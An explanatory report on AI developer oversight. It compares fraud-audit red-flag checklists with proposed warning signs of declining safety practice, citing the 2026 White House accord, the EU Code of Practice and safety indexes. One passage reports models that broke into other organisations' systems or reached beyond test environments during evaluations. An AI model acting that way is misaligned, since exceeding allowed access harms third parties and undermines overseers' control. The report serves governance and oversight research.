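# How well warning-sign checklists help overseers detect unsafe AI development practices

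## What a warning-sign checklist is and who oversees AI developers

A warning-sign checklist is a fixed list of observable facts that someone checking an organisation must mark one by one as present or absent. Each fact is on the list because people expect to see it more often where something is wrong. Financial auditors have used lists of these facts, which they call red flags or fraud risk factors, to look for accounting fraud for more than forty years, and researchers have tested how well the lists work. Overseers are starting to do a similar job at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These overseers are board members, board committees and outside auditors who check a company's conduct without running it. Part of their job is to notice when safety practice is getting worse, often from evidence that the company's own managers supply.

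### How auditors came to list warning signs

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an independent auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Auditors test a selection of records rather than every transaction, question staff, and compare the figures with what they would expect. They aim for what the profession calls reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but not certainty.

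The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AU Section 316*, the text of a 2002 standard that newer rules have since replaced, defines fraud as an intentional act, rather than an error, that produces a material misstatement in a company's accounts. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Managers may invent sales or leave out debts, or an employee may steal from the company and falsify records to cover the theft.

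Fraud is harder to find than error because somebody is hiding it. Managers can override the controls that other employees must follow. Several employees can give an auditor the same false explanation, and an outside party can confirm a transaction that never took place. Auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as forgery experts, so a test that works well on honest mistakes may fail on fraud. For this reason, auditors also look at the circumstances around the accounts. For example, an auditor who can't tell that an invoice is forged can still see that the chief executive's bonus depends on the sales figure.

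In the United States, the lists developed through three Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. SAS 53 (1988) required auditors to plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance of finding material "errors and irregularities", and gave examples of circumstances that raise the risk. SAS 82 (1997) named fraud explicitly and required auditors to assess the risk of it specifically, recording which risk factors they had found and how they had responded. SAS 99 replaced it in 2002, the year after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* now applies to audits of listed companies.

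SAS 99 sorts its risk factors under three headings that accountants know as the fraud triangle. The idea is that three conditions are generally present when people commit fraud:

- **Incentive or pressure**, a reason to do it. One listed example is managers whose pay depends heavily on aggressive targets for the share price or profits.
- **Opportunity**, circumstances that make it possible. An example is a single person or small group who dominates management with no controls to compensate.
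- **Attitude or rationalisation**, a way of justifying it to oneself. An example is management that fails to correct known problems in good time.

Some of these headings are harder to fill in than others. An auditor can read a bonus contract, but observing that someone has the attitude to commit fraud is "difficult at best", in the original wording that the PCAOB reproduces. Auditors are not allowed to conclude that a company is safe because one or two of the three conditions seem to be missing. The standard also lists the factors only as examples, in no order of importance, for auditors to adapt to each company. These examples become a checklist in the strict sense when an audit firm turns them into a form that its staff must complete.

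Besides listing warning signs, SAS 99 required members of the audit team to discuss how managers could commit and conceal a fraud, setting aside any belief that those managers were honest. Auditors ordinarily had to presume a risk of fraud in how the company recorded revenue. Even where they had identified no specific risk, they had to address the possibility that managers were overriding controls.

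Outside the United States, auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 240, which uses the same three headings (Moyes, Mohamed Din and Omar, 2009, *The Effectiveness Of The Auditing Standards To Detect Fraudulent Financial Reporting Activities*). The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in more than 130 jurisdictions, revised ISA 240 in July 2025. The revision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The UK edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 240*, changes on the same date.

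Most of the changes described in the IAASB's fact sheet on the revision, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), concern what auditors do besides completing the list of risk factors. Auditors must stay alert throughout the audit for risk factors they missed at the start, design tests that aren't biased towards confirming what management has told them, and learn how the company's whistleblower programme works. Before finishing, they must "stand back" and ask whether their original assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether they have enough evidence. The IAASB also strengthened the requirement to make some audit procedures unpredictable. These duties all guard against auditors completing the form early and then no longer looking for signs of fraud.

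### Signs to look for and steps to carry out

Familiar checklists, such as those used by pilots before take-off and surgical teams before the first incision, are lists of steps. The pilot sets the flaps, and the surgical team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation. People already know that each step is worth doing, but a busy expert may forget one. The list makes that less likely, and carrying out each step directly makes the flight or the operation safer.

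Unlike setting a switch on a cockpit checklist, marking a warning sign such as "management dominated by one person" as present changes nothing at the company. Even a correctly completed list is useful only if companies with the signs commit fraud more often than others and the auditor acts on the result. Managers who commit fraud also have a reason to hide the signs, a problem pilots don't face when checking a switch. So the success of checklists in aviation or surgery is no evidence that a list of warning signs will detect fraud, or will detect declining safety practices at an AI developer.

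Evidence that a checklist works has to come from counting cases. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the checklist flags. A checklist that flags 70 of 100 fraudulent companies, for example, has a detection rate of 70 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are bad. An overseer needs all three figures, because a checklist that flags every company has a perfect detection rate but can't separate bad companies from sound ones.

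In the PCAOB text of SAS 99, risk factors do not necessarily indicate fraud but "often are present in circumstances where fraud exists". This definition addresses detection but not how often the same facts turn up at honest companies, which must be very often for some items. The list includes rapid growth and the need to raise money to stay competitive, including money for major research. Both would describe a typical AI developer in an ordinary year.

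Auditors' confidence in warning signs doesn't show that the signs work. Moyes and colleagues asked 600 external, internal and government auditors in Malaysia to rate from 1 to 5 how effective each red flag was at detecting fraud. The 135 who replied gave most of the flags an average close to 4. But the researchers compared those ratings with the auditors' backgrounds, not with actual frauds, so the survey measures only what the auditors believed.

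### Who oversees AI developers

AI developers have largely judged the safety of their own technology. The US federal government has some access to it but little formal power over it. A June 2026 executive order created a process for developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the process is voluntary and that the government cannot use it to approve or block a launch. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). California and the European Union have passed their own laws on the most capable models.

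Directors have legal duties to oversee their companies, and researchers have proposed a fuller system of frontier AI auditing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, gives boards and outside auditors a stated role at several developers at once. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The company leaders came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though reports from December list SpaceX in place of xAI.

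Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which are summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The September text had no dates, but the companies and the task force agreed on some on 3 December. These are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise of September 2026 | Dates agreed in December 2026 |
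|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
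| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Recent incidents prompted the wording on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during evaluations. Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

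The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, found no clear penalty for a company that misses a date. The promise about the board is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

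The December dates are also a list of steps. If a company forms the team, hires the auditor and convenes the committee on time, an observer learns only that they are in place. Whether they would notice a decline in safety practice depends on matters the accord leaves open. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding outsider or a firm that helped design the controls under review. An auditor could also accept a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a verdict on the whole system.

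Desai's interest does not make the point wrong, and the accord's wording suggests a further difficulty. The external auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The intention is presumably the developer's, and the minimum standards due in January are internal. A developer could therefore lower its own requirements, meet them, and pass such an assessment while its safety practice got worse.

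### How fraud differs from worsening safety practice

Financial auditors have a clearer standard to apply, because accounting fraud is a misstatement under written rules that the company did not write. AI developers have few agreed safety standards of that kind. The nearest equivalent is often the developer's own safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and the developer can revise that policy. Two careful overseers could therefore disagree about whether the same shortened round of testing was a problem.

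The other large difference is intent. Safety practice can decline without anyone choosing it, for instance when an earlier release date leaves less time for tests, or when experienced staff resign and their replacements know less. But the PCAOB text notes that fraud need not begin as a grand plan either, since managers may persuade themselves that a misstatement is temporary, or merely an aggressive reading of complicated rules. Two sides of the fraud triangle also carry over fairly well, because commercial pressure and weak supervision can reduce care as well as honesty. The third, attitude, carries over less well, because people who have not noticed a decline do not need to rationalise it.

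This could make a checklist more or less effective. Managers who do not know that their practices are getting worse have less reason to hide the signs, so a checklist might work better on them than on fraudsters. But an overseer can detect the decline only by knowing what the practices were like before, whereas a misstatement is in a particular year's accounts. An auditor hired in December 2026 may have no earlier audit to compare with.

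Fraud researchers can also compare the warning signs at honest companies with those at companies that regulators or courts have found falsified their accounts in particular years. There is no similar record for AI developers, and the accord has only six corporate signatories. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for AI developers until people agree on which developers' practices got worse, and when. The fraud studies are therefore only indirect evidence about overseers of AI developers.

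## Warning signs proposed for AI developers

Because there is no record of past declines to learn from, anyone writing a list of warning signs for AI developers has to start from documents that describe careful practice and work out what would show that a developer is becoming less careful.

Several documents now propose warning signs for AI developers. They were written to help companies comply with a law, to grade companies publicly, to borrow risk management from older industries, or to argue for a new kind of audit. The signs are informed proposals, but nobody has checked them against real cases of decline.

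### How people work and what the board hears

The closest thing to an official list comes from the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

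One measure in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Staff who assess risks have the incentives and independence to judge them without bias.
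- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

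All seven describe a healthy company, so an overseer has to look for their opposites, which works better for some than for others. A company can send the yearly reminder on time while its staff grow afraid to speak. Survey answers are more useful, particularly if the company repeats the same questions and a smaller share of staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. Use of the reporting channels is hard to interpret. Many reports may mean that staff trust the channel or that a lot is going wrong, and no reports may mean that staff are afraid or that there was little to report.

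Bad news can also get lost when nobody is afraid to report it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that managers at each level have incentives to report good results, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs about risk. If each of four layers of management passes on half the problems it hears about, the board learns of one in sixteen without any manager lying. Inaccurate reports to the board therefore belong on the list of warning signs even where nobody suspects dishonesty.

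A board can notice the inaccuracy only if it has a second source of information. The EU Code describes an arrangement that would supply one. A board committee oversees risk management, an executive who does not run research or products monitors the risks, and an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the system is adequate. If the head of product reports that testing is complete but the internal auditor finds tests outstanding, the directors can mark the discrepancy.

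The Code also asks boards to oversee the staff, money, information and computing power given to the people responsible for safety. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team with every researcher it was promised may still be unable to run its tests because product teams are using the chips.

Campos and colleagues want the executives who make decisions about risk to be different people from those who advise on them, since deadlines and performance targets otherwise tend to take priority. This separation achieves little if the executives routinely overrule the advice, so overruled advice is worth recording too.

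### Tests, documents and deadlines

Other signs involve dates and documents, so there is less to dispute. The Code asks developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The figure is only an example, and some teams may test well in less time. An overseer will usually learn more by comparing the testing time with what the developer allowed for earlier models. If a team had five weeks to test the last model and only two to test a more capable successor, it probably checked less the second time.

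Signatories must also send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, called these reports "basically system cards". A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. But the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so a developer that hasn't published a system card may still have sent a report to the AI Office.

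Accounting offers a way to judge how reliable a system card is. Managers write system cards, like financial statements, about their own work, and outsiders rely on them because they can't inspect that work themselves. An AI developer's safeguards resemble a company's internal controls. A company might use controls to prevent the employee who approves an invoice from also paying it, while an AI developer uses filters to block dangerous requests and security to prevent theft of the model. Financial auditors consider both statements and controls because weak controls are a reason to doubt the figures.

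In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar pair of jobs for AI auditors. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using confidential material for both. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate financial statements do, and they want a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

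The resemblance is limited because accounts have to balance, so an omission may leave a visible gap. A developer, however, has considerable freedom to choose which tests go into a system card. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to send a first report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The count starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring could take two months to discover an incident, report it the next day and still meet the deadline. An overseer needs to know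 both how long the developer took to discover the incident and how long it then took to report it.

It's harder to say when a developer has loosened its safety framework, but Campos and colleagues supply two useful terms. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. Once the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level, and if it can't, development stops until it can. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, must have a specified level of security.

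A developer can loosen a rule like this by raising the score that triggers protection, lowering the protection required, or dropping the promise to stop. Any of these may be sensible if the evidence about the risk has improved. These changes deserve more suspicion when a model is about to reach the limit, because that is when the rule would start to burden the company. The Code makes such changes easier to find by requiring signatories to attach a changelog to each update, with the reasons, a version number and a date.

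Most of the paired indicators measure models and protections rather than the company's conduct. A developer that has exceeded one of its limits without the matching protection has already failed. An overseer who finds this should act on it instead of counting it as one sign among several.

### What outsiders can see

Two organisations already rate developers, mostly from public material. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

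These grades measure how good a developer's practice is, but an overseer looking for decline needs to know how it has changed. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which allows some comparison. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI from D to F. But a grade can fall even if practice has not worsened. The institute had added indicators on harmful incidents and military work, a new reviewer had joined the panel, and reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators also have little to do with how a company tests or protects its models, such as whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

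The institute acknowledges that it must assume official company reports are truthful, that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Its reviewers would struggle to observe most of the seven signs on the EU's list.

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rates developers' written safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scoring the old and new versions of a framework against the same criteria can help overseers detect whether it has been loosened, but not whether the developer follows either version.

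The sources agree on many points, partly because some of them share authors. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both of its papers and on the one by Brundage and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks. A sign that appears in several of these documents therefore isn't necessarily well supported.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see far more than the raters do, including governance records, how a company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole more fully. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and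 only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor hired in December 2026 will therefore probably fill in much of any checklist from information that managers have supplied. Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", which is a clear risk for a list like the one below.

### A working list of ten signs

Each of these signs has some basis in the documents above. The last column gives a reason the sign might appear at a developer with sound safety practices.

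| Warning sign | Who holds the data | Can outsiders see it? | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing gets shorter | Evaluation teams; outside evaluators, for their own tests | Rarely, unless the developer publishes the dates | Automated tests run faster, or the model differs little from one already tested |
| A system card comes out late or not at all | The team that writes it; regulators may hold a fuller report | Yes | An earlier card covers what is only a small update |
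| The developer loosens its safety framework as its models near the limits | Policy staff and the board | Yes, if both versions are public | Experience has shown that the old limit was badly drawn |
| Safety staff leave | Human resources | Partly; senior departures make the news, but overall turnover does not | Better offers elsewhere, or normal turnover |
| The developer reports an incident late | Security and incident teams | Only once the incident is public | Investigators needed time to establish the model's role |
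| Promised staff, money or computing power do not reach safety teams | Finance staff, and whoever allocates computing power | Rarely | Hiring took longer than planned |
| The board receives inaccurate reports | Directors, internal auditors and the staff whose work the reports describe | No | The facts changed after someone wrote the report |
| Staff stop raising concerns, or suffer for raising them | Human resources, lawyers and whoever runs the staff survey | Partly | There was little to report, or a dismissal had another cause |
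| The developer gives outsiders less access or information | Whoever manages contracts with evaluators and answers enquiries | Partly | A security problem, or a change of evaluator |
| Managers overrule safety advice | Whoever keeps the minutes and decision records | Rarely | The advisers were too cautious, and managers recorded why |

Outsiders can reliably see only the late system card and the loosened framework, both of which concern documents that developers choose to publish. The public mostly cannot see the signs closest to management's decisions, such as undelivered resources and overruled advice, but a director can see them by asking for the records. A board that relies only on public information is failing to use this access.

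A newly appointed auditor could establish a baseline by asking for the number of testing days, release date and system card date for each of the last few models, along with safety staff turnover over the same period. Some of the signs are connected. If several experienced evaluators resign, the next round of tests may be shorter and the system card late, and an overseer who marks all three signs would be counting one problem three times.

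### Four signs in recent cases

Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) presents as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

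Anthropic wrote that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds, though it was unsure whether they had passed them, and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Its stated reasons were that tests of dangerous capabilities produced ambiguous results, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher requirements so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

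The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside experts. An overseer would have to mark the warning sign as present and then judge whether weaker promises with more disclosure are worse overall. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, yet they gave its safety framework the highest grade among the nine companies.

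They found the same loosening at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the four companies with the best overall grades all show this sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework to loosen, so they would look better than Anthropic on a checklist that covered only loosening. An overseer should record a missing framework as missing rather than unchanged.

Keeping track of revisions takes work. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the nearly two and a half years before that. Overseers can't tell from these counts alone whether the later changes loosened or tightened the policy.

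The warning sign at OpenAI was the resignation of David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Robinson left after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

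One resignation is weak evidence about staff turnover, even alongside reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Robinson's deserves more weight than most because the job involved writing the documents that outsiders rely on. But the quoted criticism is of a method that Robinson credits with OpenAI's success so far. Robinson worries that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, which would make the same practice more dangerous even if the practice itself had not got worse. OpenAI's directors could learn more from records, unavailable to outsiders, of how many safety staff left this year and last, who replaced them, and what the departing staff said when they left.

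At xAI, the warning sign was a loss of information. The company did not return the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which the institute describes as the first time this had happened since the Index's first edition. The survey covers whistleblowing, outside testing before release and safety teams, all of which are hard to study from public documents. xAI may simply not have wanted to help an advocacy group that had just given it a D. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so xAI's fall to an F is not independent evidence that its safety practice got worse.

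The example from Meta is about whistleblowing. The institute's reviewers thought the company's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company. Meta did complete the survey, which has 16 questions on whistleblowing. Companies can enforce non-disparagement agreements for reasons unrelated to safety, so a director would want to know how often Meta had done so, against whom, and whether the criticism was about safety.

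## Whether listed signs separate fraudulent companies from honest ones

Nobody has tested the signs proposed for AI developers on real cases, but accounting researchers have been testing lists of fraud warning signs since the 1980s. The value of their results depends largely on whether the researchers examined any honest companies.

### Lists built from known frauds

Albrecht and Romney (1980), in *Auditing Implications Derived from a Review of Cases and Articles Relating to Fraud*, describe how their team wrote one of the early lists. The researchers reviewed more than 1,500 books, articles and papers, interviewed perpetrators and victims of fraud, and contacted 65 organisations that deal with it. They listed everything that seemed to go with fraud, then reviewed 72 past cases and kept each sign they could link to at least one.

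Albrecht and Romney's published list has 78 red flags, from heavy personal debts to the use of many different banks. They considered their test demanding because someone writing about a fraud may not have mentioned every sign that was there. But a sign could stay on the list if it was found in only one of 72 cases, and the test included no honest companies.

The researchers also published a tally for 27 of the cases. Very rapid expansion appeared in 23 of them and a dominant top management in 22. The most frequent sign, found in 24 cases, was a person in a position of trust who knew the company's operations well, a description that also fits senior managers at almost any honest company. Albrecht and Romney acknowledged that they had not yet assessed how well the flags predicted fraud.

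Some of the flags also partly reflect hindsight. Unethical management appears in 23 of the 27 cases in the tally, but the people who wrote about those managers already knew about the fraud. Suspension from a stock exchange appears in 14, and exchanges often suspend a company's shares because a fraud has come to light. An auditor working while the fraud was still hidden might have seen neither sign. Anyone who picks warning signs from past disasters runs this risk, because ordinary facts can look sinister once the outcome is known.

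Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham (1989) studied 77 material frauds from auditors' own experience. They sorted the signs into conditions, motivation and attitude, and found at least one sign of each kind in most of the cases. But Tseng and Chang (2006), in *Effects Of A Decision Aid For The Assessment Of Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, point out that a sample containing only frauds cannot show whether the signs distinguish fraudulent companies from honest ones.

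A long list makes the problem worse. Suppose a list has 14 signs under each of three headings, and each sign appears independently at one in ten honest companies. The chance that an honest company has at least one sign under a given heading is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77 percent. About 46 percent of honest companies (0.77³) would have at least one sign under each of the three headings, which is the pattern that Loebbecke and colleagues found in most frauds.

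### What the honest companies add

A sign is diagnostic if it is clearly more common, or clearly less common, in fraudulent companies than in honest ones. Testing this requires four counts: fraudulent companies with and without the sign, and honest companies with and without it. A study of known frauds provides only the first two.

Skousen (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Relevance and Predictive Ability of the SAS 99*, collected all four for dozens of possible signs. The study paired 86 companies that the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had accused of fraud with 86 similar companies that it had not. One of the signs was a chief executive who also chairs the board. Per 100 companies, the figures were:

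| | Fraudulent companies | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive also chairs the board | 71 | 59 |
| Someone else chairs the board | 29 | 41 |

This sign was present in 71 percent of the fraudulent companies (its detection rate) and 59 percent of the comparison companies (its false-alarm rate). The ratio of the two rates is 1.2, so the sign is only slightly more common where there is fraud. Someone who saw only the left-hand column would conclude that the sign belongs on the list because it is present in most frauds. If the comparison companies had also scored 71 percent, the ratio would be 1 and an auditor would learn nothing from finding the sign.

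A rarer sign can be more informative. The accounting firm Marcum (2010) summarises a larger comparison in which 26 percent of fraudulent companies had changed auditors, against 12 percent of the others. Fraudulent companies were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to have changed auditors, although about three in four had not. The count included changes up to the last set of falsified accounts, so some companies may have changed auditors well after the fraud began. In Skousen's sample, the figures were 12 percent against 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

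These ratios show how far a sign should shift an auditor's opinion. The probability that a flagged company is fraudulent also depends on how common fraud is.

### Tests on fraudulent and honest companies

Albrecht and Romney returned to their red flags in 1986 with the help of audit partners. Only about a third of the flags were significant predictors of fraud, according to Moyes (2007) in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99 Red Flags*. Most of these were personal characteristics of managers rather than facts about the company. Moyes describes the result as what the partners perceived, so it is weaker evidence than a count of cases would be. If it is roughly right, about two thirds of the flags took up auditors' time and did little to help them detect fraud.

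Bell and Carcello (2000), in *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting*, supplied the honest companies that Loebbecke and colleagues had lacked. They took the same 77 frauds and added 305 audit engagements without fraud. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each sign a weight and turns the total into an estimated probability of fraud:

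p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if a sign is present and 0 if absent, and each b is that sign's weight. A sign that is equally common in fraudulent and honest companies, and unrelated to the other signs, gets a weight near zero. An auditor who just counts ticks gives every sign the same weight.

The final formula needed only a handful of items:

- a weak internal control environment
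- rapid growth
- inadequate or inconsistent profitability relative to other companies
- managers who put undue emphasis on meeting profit forecasts
- managers who lied to the auditors or were overly evasive
- whether the company was publicly or privately owned
- weak controls combined with an aggressive attitude to financial reporting

The formula assessed risk significantly more accurately than practising auditors did in the 77 fraud cases, but there was no significant difference for the honest companies. This is some of the best evidence that a short, weighted list of warning signs can help.

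However, it has two weaknesses. Tseng and Chang note that the frauds and the honest cases came from different periods, so a difference in growth, for example, might partly reflect the state of the economy. Also, auditors often don't learn that managers lied until the fraud comes out, so an auditor using the formula during an audit might have to leave the item about lying blank.

Tseng and Chang repeated the exercise in Taiwan with 45 fraudulent and 206 honest engagements from the 20 largest audit firms. They built their formula on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest, which is a good way to check whether it works on other companies. The formula classified both groups more accurately than the auditors did. But the auditors who supplied the cases were describing engagements from up to ten years earlier and knew how each one had ended, so hindsight could have influenced their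 answers, and a better formula would not correct for that.

Skousen avoided that problem by using only documents that companies had already filed, but this meant using rough stand-ins for many of the risk factors in SAS 99. With 41 of these measures and only 172 companies, a formula can fit chance patterns in the sample, and the results show that this happened. A formula with all 41 measures misclassified 21 percent of the companies used to build it. When Skousen left out each company in turn and classified it with a formula built on the others, the error rate rose to 40 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

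The best formula used four measures: the share of independent directors on the audit committee, the shares held by managers who each owned more than 5 percent of the company, the shares held by all insiders, and whether the chief executive chaired the board. Skousen's summary gives 72 percent as the formula's success rate on fraudulent companies, but in the detailed results that is the success rate on honest companies. The formula caught 56 of the 86 fraudulent companies (65 percent) and wrongly flagged 24 of the 86 honest ones (28 percent).

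That is still better than earlier formulas based on financial ratios, which by Skousen's account missed between 58 and 98 percent of frauds. But the 65 percent figure is probably too high, because Skousen chose the four measures using data from all 172 companies, including the one left out of each test.

Matching also inflates the share of flagged companies that were fraudulent. Of the 80 companies the formula flagged, 56 (70 percent) were fraudulent, but so were half of all the companies in the sample. The share would be far lower in an ordinary group of companies, where fraud is much rarer.

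Matching also makes some questions impossible to answer, such as whether fraud is more common in high technology than in other industries. Skousen paired each fraudulent company with an honest one from the same or a related industry, so the fact that about 40 percent of the fraudulent companies were in high technology doesn't show that such companies are riskier.

The ownership measures show how hard it can be to turn a formula back into a checklist. Skousen advises caution about companies with high insider ownership. But once the formula accounts for large management shareholdings, higher insider ownership lowers the estimated risk. The two measures overlap, and insider ownership on its own barely differed between the groups. An auditor who treated high insider ownership as a warning sign would be reading it in the opposite way from the formula.

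The most useful signs also differed between studies. Skousen, Smith and Wright (2009), in *Detecting and predicting financial statement fraud*, again compared fraudulent companies with matched honest ones and found seven significant measures. These included rapid growth in assets and a need for outside finance, neither of which was in the best formula of 2004. Independent audit committees were associated with less fraud in both studies. But this sign may no longer help distinguish fraudulent companies from honest ones, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required every company to have an independent audit committee. Skousen raised this possibility in the original study.

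### What auditors rate highly and what predicts fraud

Auditors tend to trust signs about managers' attitudes most. Moyes asked external and internal auditors to rate the 42 red flags in SAS 99, and both groups rated attitude and rationalisation the most effective category. Most of the earlier surveys that Moyes reviews had similar results. In 1996, for example, auditors at one of the largest firms ranked client dishonesty as the most worrying management attitude.

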